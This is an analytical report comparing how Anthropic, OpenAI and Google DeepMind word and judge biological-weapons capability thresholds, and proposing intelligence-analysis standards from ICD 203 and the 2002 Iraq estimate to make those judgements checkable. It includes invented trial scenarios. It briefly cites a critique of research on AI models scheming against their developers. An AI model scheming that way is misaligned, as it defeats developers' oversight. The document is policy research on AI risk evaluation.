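# Vague capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks, and whether intelligence analytic standards can make them checkable

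## What a capability threshold is and what it means to judge one

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company names the abilities that would make its models dangerous and says what it will do once a model has them. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company's ordinary precautions are no longer enough. A typical threshold is reached when a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to obtain a weapon of mass destruction. That wording leaves much open to interpretation, and the company that built the model makes the determination, which is the decision about whether the model has reached the threshold.

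Intelligence analysts do similar work. They use incomplete evidence to judge what others can do, sometimes while their superiors hope for a particular answer. In the United States, they work under written standards. Few people have examined whether those standards could make AI companies' determinations easier to check.

### From threat to safeguard

A company starts its framework with a threat model, a plausible route from an AI model's abilities to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the routes companies most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automation of AI research. The company then sets a threshold somewhere along the route. Google DeepMind, for instance, looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm.

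Next, staff or outside contractors test the model, typically during training, before release and again afterwards. They may use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a known scoring method, and may also run an uplift trial, in which some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Uplift is the difference the model makes to a person's chance of success, compared with a baseline of whatever tools and help the person would have had anyway. A poorly prompted model can seem less capable than it is, so seven of the frameworks METR compared include plans for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability.

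Someone then has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, and making clear who is accountable for the decision. Developers' practices vary. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, criticises the leadership's power to override it. The index also says it remains unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

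If the company finds that a model has crossed a threshold, its framework calls for safeguards, usually including better protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy) and tighter limits on what users can get out of it. OpenAI has two levels. At "High", the safeguards must be in place before release, and at "Critical", they must be in place during development. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

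METR introduced the if-then form of these promises (if a model can do this, then we must have that in place) in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) recorded that three months later only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies. Writers at the time often called the triggering ability a "tripwire". A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, proposed that a good tripwire should connect to a plausible threat model, and offered its own list of candidates to provoke discussion.

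As of December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All but Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had capability thresholds. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded on evidence up to June 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral still had no full framework, even though Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had signed the Seoul pledge.

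Most of the thresholds are described in words. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the science is young; xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores. An alternative is to set a limit on risk instead of capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a limit is closer to what people care about, but it requires an estimate of the risk, and reliable methods for making one are lacking.

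Experts in one survey seemed to care more about being able to check a threshold than about whether it was a number. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists in autumn 2024. They agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56 on a scale from −2 to 2) and least that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43). The statement that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative drew the largest share of neutral answers, 32.2%. The survey is two years old, and Schuett, Choi and colleagues concede that its questions may have implied that thresholds are a good thing.

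### Where the vagueness gets in

It helps to separate the wording of a threshold, the evidence a company accepts, and the step from that evidence to a decision about whether a model meets the threshold. An invented company, Harrow, can illustrate all three. Harrow has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can "significantly help a person with basic training to break into a company's network".

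Harrow runs a trial with 40 beginners in a sealed practice environment. Of the 20 who have the model, 9 succeed, and of the 20 who have only a search engine, 5 do. This could count as "significant help" because the success rate nearly doubled, from 25% to 45%, or fall short because more than half of the people with the model failed. The choice of baseline matters as much as the wording. If the comparison group had been free to use last year's AI models, perhaps 8 of them would have succeeded, and the uplift would have nearly disappeared. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls the choice of baseline an open question in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

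The phrase "a person with basic training" is also vague. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, describes each actor as standing on a partly built ladder below a gate. The rungs are expertise, money, equipment and access, and the model adds a few more. The same added rungs may take a well-equipped laboratory through the gate but leave a novice far below it, so a claim about what a model enables means little unless the assessor specifies the actor and the rungs that actor already has.

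Suppose Harrow rewords its threshold as a rise of at least 15 percentage points in a beginner's chance of success, compared with using a search engine. People can still disagree about what counts as evidence for it. Harrow has the trial, a benchmark on which the model scored 85%, and the opinions of specialists who watched the model work. One assessor considers the benchmark conclusive, while another rejects it because answering questions about a task is different from doing the task.

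Real evidence splits in the same way. The CSIS explainer cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. These results are compatible because the first study measured writing and the second measured laboratory work, but assessors who accept only one of the two will reach different views of the model depending on which they accept. Some determinations rest on simpler evidence. Anthropic based one about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out.

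Finally, suppose everyone at Harrow agrees that the trial is the right evidence and that 15 points is the right line. The measured rise is 20 points, but each group had only 20 people, so an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 49. One team reasons that the best estimate is above the line, so the model has crossed it. Another replies that the trial doesn't rule out a rise of zero, so nobody has shown that the model crossed it. A cautious colleague points to the upper end of the interval and wants the safeguards regardless. All of them have read the results correctly. They disagree because Harrow never set a standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before the threshold counts as crossed, or as not crossed.

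This last gap, between a test result and a published conclusion, is easy to overlook because both seem reliable. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces the step from one to the other in OpenAI and Anthropic documents, and argues that a score becomes consequential when a company's report turns it into a claim about capability or remaining risk.

High stakes can justify acting on a low probability that a threshold has been crossed, but they shouldn't change how a company estimates that probability. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that letting the importance of an outcome influence how evidence is read invites groupthink and confirmation bias. Harrow could judge a crossing to be 30% likely and also have a policy of adding safeguards once the likelihood reaches 10%. An outsider could then dispute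 the estimate and the policy separately, which is impossible if the company says only that the threshold has been "crossed".

### Auditable and repeatable

A determination is auditable if an outsider with the record can trace each step from the evidence to the conclusion and find errors. It is repeatable if separate qualified teams reach the same determination from the same evidence. A determination can have either property without the other, though people conflate them.

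A determination can be fully auditable and still not repeatable. Suppose Harrow publishes everything: the trial data, the threshold, the minutes of the meeting, and the deciding team's reason, which was that the best estimate lay above the threshold. An outsider can follow all of it and find no mistake, but a second team that wants proof of an effect before it acts will reach the opposite answer from the same file. If Harrow instead uses a secret test with a fixed pass mark, any team that runs it will get the same result, but nobody outside can tell whether the test has anything to do with the danger. A repeatable result can also be wrong, since two teams can make the same mistake.

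The *AI Safety Index* illustrates the difference, though it covers companies rather than models. Seven experts receive the same evidence, which the Future of Life Institute publishes at length. They grade each company from A to F in the domains they know, with no fixed weights for the 37 indicators. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. Readers can therefore check the evidence closely but cannot see how far the experts agreed, which is the first thing they would need to know to judge whether the grading is repeatable. The institute acknowledges a tension between giving experts discretion and keeping their grading consistent.

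*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi) separates the quality of a document from confidence in its evidence, because a well-organised report may rest on tests that no reader can inspect. An audit of the document alone would pass such a report, so an audit of the determination has to examine the tests as well.

### What intelligence analysis might lend

Four tools of intelligence analysis are relevant to these problems. In source grading, an analyst rates the reliability of a source and the credibility of its information separately. In alternative-hypothesis analysis, the analyst tests the evidence against several explanations instead of collecting support for a favourite. A numeric likelihood expresses the probability that a statement is true as a percentage or range, instead of just "probably". In a confidence statement, the analyst explains how well founded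 that likelihood is, given the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203 (*ICD 203*), the rulebook for US intelligence analysts, covers much of this practice and also requires agencies to review their finished products against its standards.

The tools might reveal that a threshold is vague, though none of them would rewrite it. Nobody can honestly assign a 70% probability to "the model significantly helps beginners" without first deciding what would make that statement true.

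Few proposals explicitly apply such methods to AI capabilities. The clearest is *From Benchmark to Threat Model*, an essay on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It treats AI policy as a developing "warning failure" like Pearl Harbor, where the signals existed but nobody put them together. The essay borrows three methods from intelligence analysis. The first is threat assessment based on capability alone, because an AI system's intent is too ambiguous to assess. The second is red-team analysis, which here means searching for the worst plausible course of a trend. The third is structured analytic techniques, a family of exercises that require analysts to state their assumptions.

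The essay is more a call to action than a procedure. It predicts that AI will do most frontier AI research by some point between 2027 and 2030, but doesn't derive that range. It addresses policymakers and never works through whether a model has crossed a particular company's threshold. That work matters because a judgement of the underlying ability depends heavily on which test the assessor accepts. By the essay's own figures, the best models scored 93.9% on one test of software engineering and 23% on a harder successor. The essay also argues that governments should fix their responses to given thresholds in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) covers a related topic but expresses more caution about automatic trip wires. It presents tracking indicators as useful for steady assessment and a shared vocabulary, without a commitment to specific responses.

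Older work applied ICD 203 to the question of whether users can trust what an AI system produces, rather than whether the system is dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) used the directive as a starting point for AI standards and offered a model sentence with slots for the probability of a result, the sources behind it and the analyst's confidence. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) turned the directive's standards into a scorecard. More recent writing, such as a 2024 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, mostly examines whether AI tools that help intelligence analysts can meet the analysts' own standards.

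The language has at least been used outside government. The Center for Internet Security's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* explains how that organisation's cyber-threat team follows the directive in its reports, using set terms for likelihood and stating confidence separately. Closer to frontier AI, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) addresses the confidence problem with methods from safety engineering and draws little on intelligence practice. None of these works sets out how an assessor would grade an uplift trial as a source, or which rival explanations an assessor should rule out before accepting a good benchmark score. To find out what the tools would change, one has to apply them to determinations that companies have already published.

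## How three companies define the biological-weapons threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have at least one capability threshold for help with biological weapons. The thresholds differ on who the model helps, what that person is trying to do, how much help counts, what baseline that help is measured against and how severe the harm would have to be. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's even if everyone agreed on what it can do.

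### Five parts of a threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for non-novel (known) weapons applies to a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic describes catastrophic risks as the most severe ones, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, but declines to tie the term to a specific legal definition. Anthropic gives no baseline for the non-novel weapons threshold, so a reader can't tell whether to compare the model with a library, a search engine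 or an older chatbot.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons applies to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In footnotes, Anthropic describes the model's user as a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. With the model, this team could take a weapon from design to deployment without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists ("e.g., hundreds"). The team would have needed such a specialist in, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must have the potential to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

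Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the work itself when connected to tools, without human involvement. Throughout the framework, OpenAI uses "severe harm" to mean thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

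Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has the briefest wording. A model crosses the threshold if it gives uplift to actors with low to medium resources "in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is normally the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The framework doesn't list the scenarios or give a number for "severe". The baseline is a world without generative AI. The threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google tracks a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

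| Threshold | Who gets the help | Task | How much help | Baseline | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and deploy | "Significantly help" | None given | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Everything from design to deployment | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | At least comparable to COVID-19 |
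| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | "Meaningful" assistance that "enables" them | Unlimited access to 2021 tools | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars (set for the whole framework) |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a novel threat, or complete the work on a regulated or novel one | "Enable", or do it without human intervention | None given in the threshold | For a novel threat, comparable to the most dangerous class of biological agents |
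| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Unlisted "reference scenarios" | Uplift that adds expected harm | No generative AI | "Severe", with no number |

Google defines actors by their resources, while OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's non-novel threshold define them by their training. A trained biologist with little money fits Google's description but isn't a novice. A wealthy group with only basic training counts as novices under OpenAI's threshold but may have too many resources for Google's. OpenAI's threshold also requires the novice only to create the threat, while Anthropic's requires them to deploy it as well. A model that helped create the threat but not deploy it could therefore cross only OpenAI's threshold.

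All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that calls the choice of baseline an open question, and each uses a different one. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021. Google's excludes generative AI but includes everything else available now, including any websites and laboratory services that have appeared since 2021. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons includes the chatbots of 2023, which could already explain a great deal of biology.

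A baseline with a fixed date captures the total effect of many small improvements. If a company compared each model only with its predecessor, none of those improvements might count as "significant", however large their sum. But a 2021 baseline becomes harder to reproduce each year, because the people in a trial have had access to newer AI models and may have learned from them, and researchers cannot undo that learning.

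Even if the companies made all five parts of the wording precise, they would still lack a fixed rule for getting from test results to a determination. OpenAI comes closest to having one. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability level. But the scores only inform the determination, which also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If a model stays below them, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability, or may ask for a deeper study. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly ahead of its main ones, and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle the question.

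### How Anthropic rewrote the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic's demanding language about scarce experts is recent. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from February, the novel-weapons threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help threat actors" make or obtain and deploy weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The example of a threat actor was a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Anthropic replaced this text in version 3.3, in May, and kept the replacement in July. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says the change would "better track the threat model of concern".

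The new text is easier to check than the February text in several ways. It adds a baseline, the AI models of 2023, and gives an indicative budget and level of education for a team previously described only as "moderately resourced". Most importantly, the new wording could be turned into a test. An assessor could give a team of recent doctoral graduates a harmless design problem that normally needs a leading specialist, let them use the model, and ask specialists to judge the result without knowing who produced it. It is harder to derive a particular test from "significantly help", because almost any improvement might qualify.

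Assessors could still interpret the new text differently. Anthropic introduces the 2023 baseline, the budget and the number of specialists with "e.g." or "for example", so a later assessor could choose different figures without breaking the policy. Anthropic writes that the team "could" do the work with the model, but doesn't specify whether that means it would probably succeed or would have one chance in twenty. It is also unclear how completely the model must replace a specialist. Suppose a model's advice is as good as a specialist's on nine problems out of ten, but the tenth stops the project. One assessor might conclude that the model has replaced most of what the specialist contributes, and another that the team still has to recruit one.

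The definition also contains a factual claim, that the expertise in question is "currently the primary barrier" to developing such weapons. If another obstacle turned out to matter more, such as practical laboratory skill that no adviser can pass on in words, a model could replace the specialist's knowledge without bringing a weapon much closer. If expertise stopped being the main barrier because models had made it easy to get, an assessor would have to decide whether "currently" meant the day of the assessment or the day Anthropic wrote the sentence. The second reading makes more sense, but under the first, the threshold could stop applying because models had made the expertise so easy to get.

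The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording narrows the threshold to one route, the replacement of scarce experts. He considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking at nothing else. Two hypothetical cases show what the threshold could miss. A model might greatly speed up a team that already has a specialist, even though the team still needs that specialist. It might also help a team organise many ordinary scientists so that it needs no world-leading one. The February text plausibly covered both cases under "significantly help", but the current text covers the second only if the assessor reads "functionally substitute" generously.

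In one respect, though, Anthropic widened the threshold. The February version required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the current version requires consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Whether the threshold is now harder to cross therefore depends on the model. A model that gives strong general help to experts is less likely to cross it than before, but one that fully replaces a rare specialist is more likely to if the weapon is about as harmful as COVID-19.

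Anthropic is clearer about what the industry should do once a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold than about what it will do itself. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal the model. It expects this to require security at roughly the fourth level of a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this industry-wide standard unilaterally. It promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for non-novel weapons, covering a wider range of uses, and policy recommendations on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

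### One trial under three texts

A hypothetical trial shows how much the wording affects the interpretation of a result. An independent laboratory recruits 150 people with science degrees and no laboratory experience. It gives them eight weeks and basic equipment to complete a harmless stand-in for one difficult stage of the work. Of the 50 people given the new AI model, 15 (30%) complete the stage, compared with 10 (20%) of the 50 given the internet and the best AI model of 2023, and 5 (10%) of the 50 given only the tools of 2021.

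The gain over the 2021 tools is 20 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 5 to 35, so the model almost certainly helped. The gain over the 2023 model is 10 points, with an interval of −7 to 27, so the model may not have helped by that comparison.

OpenAI's High level fits the trial best, because the participants are novices and the 2021 group matches the stated baseline. A cautious reader could say that a model which triples the success rate has given "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and so crosses the threshold. A sceptical reader could reply that the threshold requires assistance that "enables" novices to create a threat, and that seven in ten people with the model still failed at the only stage tested. Both readings are fair, because OpenAI doesn't say whether a model enables novices when it makes success possible for some of them or when it makes success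 likely for most. An indicative threshold chosen before the trial would reduce the disagreement, although the company's group could still depart from it.

Under Anthropic's non-novel threshold, the readers disagree about the comparison group before they have to interpret "significantly". The cautious reader uses the 2021 group and sees a clear effect. The sceptical reader uses the 2023 group, citing Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons, and sees an effect that could be zero. The policy supports neither choice over the other. The threshold also extends to deploying a weapon with catastrophic potential, while the trial covered only laboratory work, so each reader has to judge how far success at one stage is evidence of success at the whole task. Both would agree that the trial is nearly irrelevant to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, since it involved neither a well-resourced team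 nor a problem that needs a leading specialist.

Google's threshold requires the most arithmetic. Even if both readers accept that the participants count as low-resourced actors, that the 2021 group is close enough to a world without generative AI, and that this stage resembles one in Google's reference scenarios, they still have to convert a success rate into expected harm. If a beginner has a 5% chance of getting through all the other stages, with or without the model, the chance of completing everything rises from 0.5% (10% of 5%) to 1.5% (30% of 5%), a gain of one percentage point. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people and one group makes an attempt, the model adds 100 expected deaths. If ten groups make an attempt, it adds 1,000. The trial provides no information about how many groups would make an attempt.

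Even with an agreed number of groups, the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" has two natural meanings. It may require the added expected harm itself to be severe, in which case 100 expected deaths might well fall short. Or it may cover any increase in the chance of a severe event, which an attack that kills 10,000 people surely is. On the second meaning, the model crosses the threshold whether there is one group or ten.

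These readers accept the same data, so a larger trial wouldn't resolve their disagreement. It would narrow the uncertainty intervals, but it wouldn't settle which baseline to use, how to treat the untested stages or how many attackers to assume. The company could help by recording each of those choices next to the measured result.

### Precision and flexibility

The companies' best reasons for leaving the wording loose come from experience. When Anthropic moved away from prespecified tests in October 2024, it argued that such tests might miss emerging risks or react too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Google similarly says its analysis is subjective because the science of risk assessment is still developing. On this view, no fixed set of measurements can settle whether a model is dangerous, because models and testing methods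 change faster than a policy can.

A review Anthropic published at the time of that change gives examples. The company finished one round of evaluations three days late and believed the extra time improved the results. Its policy also required a sixfold safety margin between tested models and dangerous ones, but its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish that margin. The available methods could not predict the margin with confidence, so the requirement was of little use despite being precise. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance.

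Numbers can also be ambiguous. In February 2026, Anthropic defined its threshold for automated AI research partly as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified the text in April.

A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called the 2024 version "almost maximally flexible" and more ambiguous than the earlier one, and pointed out that the chief executive, who would make the decisions, had a strong incentive to release models. The commenter withdrew part of the criticism after learning that the earlier policy had not required prespecified evaluations either, but still thought the conditions for action had become weaker. Anthropic's own review gives the criticism some support. In it, the company reported missing a deadline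 by three days, a lapse it could not have identified under a rule to test "regularly".

Anthropic concedes in its current policy that the main drawback of flexibility is that one organisation's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Its preferred remedy is for third parties to judge developers' arguments. That would help with bias, but the invented trial suggests that two independent reviewers could also disagree if each had to choose the baseline.

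Much of the argument for flexibility applies only to tests. A company can change its evaluations every month and still specify whom it is worried about and what baseline it compares the model with. Anthropic has already done both for novices. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post on the 2024 version, the threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds then had a baseline of 2023-level online resources and a period of up to one year. The 2026 text still specifies the group but omits the baseline. The difficulty of designing good tests doesn't explain that omission, and Anthropic was able to supply a baseline for novel weapons in the May revision.

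Loose definitions are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in safety-critical industries. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would earn only a little over half of the possible score. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, a stated amount of risk that the company will accept. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a low score doesn't prove that a company handles its models carelessly, but it does mean that outsiders have little to hold the company to.

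Mowshowitz raises a more basic doubt about whether companies would keep to precise wording when it became inconvenient. If a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he expects the company would change the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. If a model was plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the company would act as though it had crossed. He therefore takes the policies seriously but not literally, and he wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since rules that can never loosen would have to be lax from the start, but he thinks the bar for relaxing them should be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

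Companies could address part of that concern and still revise their policies. Whenever a company rewrites a threshold, it could judge its most capable model under both the old and new wording and publish both answers with its reasons. If the answers matched, the revision would look like a clarification, as companies usually describe it. If they differed, outsiders would know which change in wording had altered the determination.

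## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate and the standards that followed

American intelligence agencies adopted their current analytic standards after misjudging Iraq's weapons in an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate. These estimates are the most authoritative written judgements the agencies make together.

### What the agencies concluded and where they went wrong

In the estimate's declassified *Key Judgments* (2002), the agencies wrote that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons", and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They had high confidence that the chemical and biological weapons existed, and moderate confidence that Iraq lacked a nuclear weapon but would probably have one by 2007 to 2009. Some agencies disagreed in print. The State Department's intelligence bureau considered the evidence for a coherent nuclear programme inadequate. It also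 agreed with Energy Department experts that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were poorly suited to enriching uranium.

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. Two years later, a presidential commission told President Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reported.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes a rushed process. Senators began asking for an estimate on 9 September 2002. The agencies received a draft on 23 September, their analysts met for a day on 25 September, and the agency heads approved the text on 1 October. Estimates typically take three to six months. The council in charge skipped its usual panel of outside experts, and its vice chairman later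 told the committee that one would only have been an "amen chorus".

The committee found that analysts, collectors and managers shared a presumption that Iraq had active and growing weapons programmes. Most of what they knew dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. When they saw Iraq buying equipment with both civilian and military uses, they took the purchases as signs of weapons work. The Los Angeles Times, in *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, quoted the committee's finding that analysts assumed sources who denied the programmes were "either lying or not knowledgeable", but valued those who reported weapons activity. Hardly any testimony could have changed their minds when they judged sources this way.

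Most reports of mobile biological-weapons facilities came from one man, code-named Curve Ball, to whom the agencies never had direct access. Readers could not tell how much of the estimate depended on him, because the agencies didn't explain the doubts about their key sources.

The agencies also overstated their certainty. The committee thought they could reasonably have concluded that Iraq might have kept some old weapons, but lacked the information to write that it "has" them. Where the agencies admitted gaps in their knowledge, the admission tended to make Iraq look more dangerous. They wrote that they were probably seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, without explaining that the programmes might instead be dormant. In a few places they built one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward, a fault the committee called "layering". If an argument has three steps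 and each is 80% likely given the one before, the conclusion is only about 51% likely. A company can make the same mistake when it reasons from a test score to a laboratory skill, and then to a finished weapon.

The public saw even less of the uncertainty. The classified text opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. In the unclassified version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the CIA left out "We judge that" and stated the claim as fact.

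Yet the classified estimate already included confidence levels, dissents and a plain statement that the agencies lacked specific information on many key points. The agencies also had formal procedures for challenging assumptions, but the committee found that they had not used them. An AI company could likewise add a confidence level and a list of limitations to a determination without letting either affect its conclusion.

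Scholars disagree about how much blame the analysts deserve. The Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, review critics who place more of the blame on policymakers and agency politics. They quote an email in which a CIA official responds to a colleague's doubts about Curve Ball by saying that "this war's going to happen regardless" of what Curve Ball had said. If those critics are right, better writing standards address only a small part of the problem.

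### From the inquiries to a directive

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, in response to the Iraq failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies. Zulauf's *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* identifies three sections of the law that bear on analysis. Section 1017 requires the director to ensure that agencies conduct alternative analysis. Section 1019 requires finished reports to be timely, objective, politically independent, drawn from all available sources and consistent with proper "tradecraft", the profession's word for its working methods. Section 1020 calls for someone analysts can go to with concerns about tradecraft or political distortion.

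ODNI turned these requirements into ICD 203 in June 2007 and replaced it with a fuller version in January 2015. Two later sets of technical amendments deal with enforcement. One, made after August 2022, strengthened the independence of the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints. The other requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year.

A companion directive, ICD 206, covers sourcing. According to Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*, it requires analysts to attach a numbered endnote whenever a judgement, alternative hypothesis or confidence level depends on a particular source. ICD 203 also encourages a source summary statement, in which analysts describe the strengths and weaknesses of their evidence as a whole and identify the sources that matter most. A determination with both features would let a reader see, for instance, that five of its six claims came from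 the same benchmark.

### The standards one by one

ICD 203 has five analytic standards. It doesn't mention AI companies, so the counterparts suggested here are extrapolations.

The first standard, objectivity, requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and to consider contrary information. Assessors at an AI company might write down before testing what result would change their minds. The second, independence from political considerations, requires analysts not to let a preference for some policy influence their judgement. The commercial equivalent of that preference is wanting to release the model on schedule. The third, timeliness, requires analysis to reach its readers early enough for them to act on it, so a company should make a determination before the release it is meant to inform. The fourth, using all available sources, would require a company to consider outsiders'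 tests as well as its own, and to identify important tests that nobody has run.

The fifth standard consists of nine tradecraft standards, which apply to the written product.

| Tradecraft standard | What it demands of a written judgement | Counterpart in a capability determination |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods, including their age and possible bias | State who ran each test, on which version of the model, how hard they tried to draw out its abilities, and who paid them |
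| 2. Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of the main judgements, confidence in their basis, and the causes of doubt | State how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold and how good the evidence is |
| 3. Information, assumptions and judgements | Keep them separate, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong | Separate a test score from the assumption that it predicts success at the real task |
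| 4. Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations and what evidence would favour them | Consider whether poor prompting explains a low score, or prior exposure to the questions a high one |
| 5. Relevance | Address what the judgement means for its readers | Identify the safeguards that the determination requires or makes unnecessary |
| 6. Argument | Put the main message first, reason consistently and acknowledge contrary evidence | Answer in the threshold's own terms and report the tests that point the other way |
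| 7. Change | Explain how the judgement differs from earlier ones and why | Compare the model with its predecessor, noting any change in tests, baseline or wording |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement possible, without avoiding difficult ones | Reach a conclusion precise enough for later evidence to prove it wrong |
| 9. Visuals | Use charts or tables where they make the point clearer | Plot the results beside the baseline and the threshold |

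Suppose Harrow, the invented company, drafts a determination that reads, "The model does not significantly help beginners." In its trial, 9 of 20 beginners succeeded with the model and 5 of 20 without it, and its threshold was a rise of 15 percentage points. To meet the standards, Harrow would have to explain that, based on the trial alone, there is roughly a 63% chance that the true rise exceeds 15 points. It would also have to disclose that each group had only 20 people, that its own staff ran the sessions, and that the group with the model may, by chance, have been more skilled. Finally, it would have to state its assumption that the practice network is as hard to break into as a real one, and explain that an easier network would make the trial overstate the danger.

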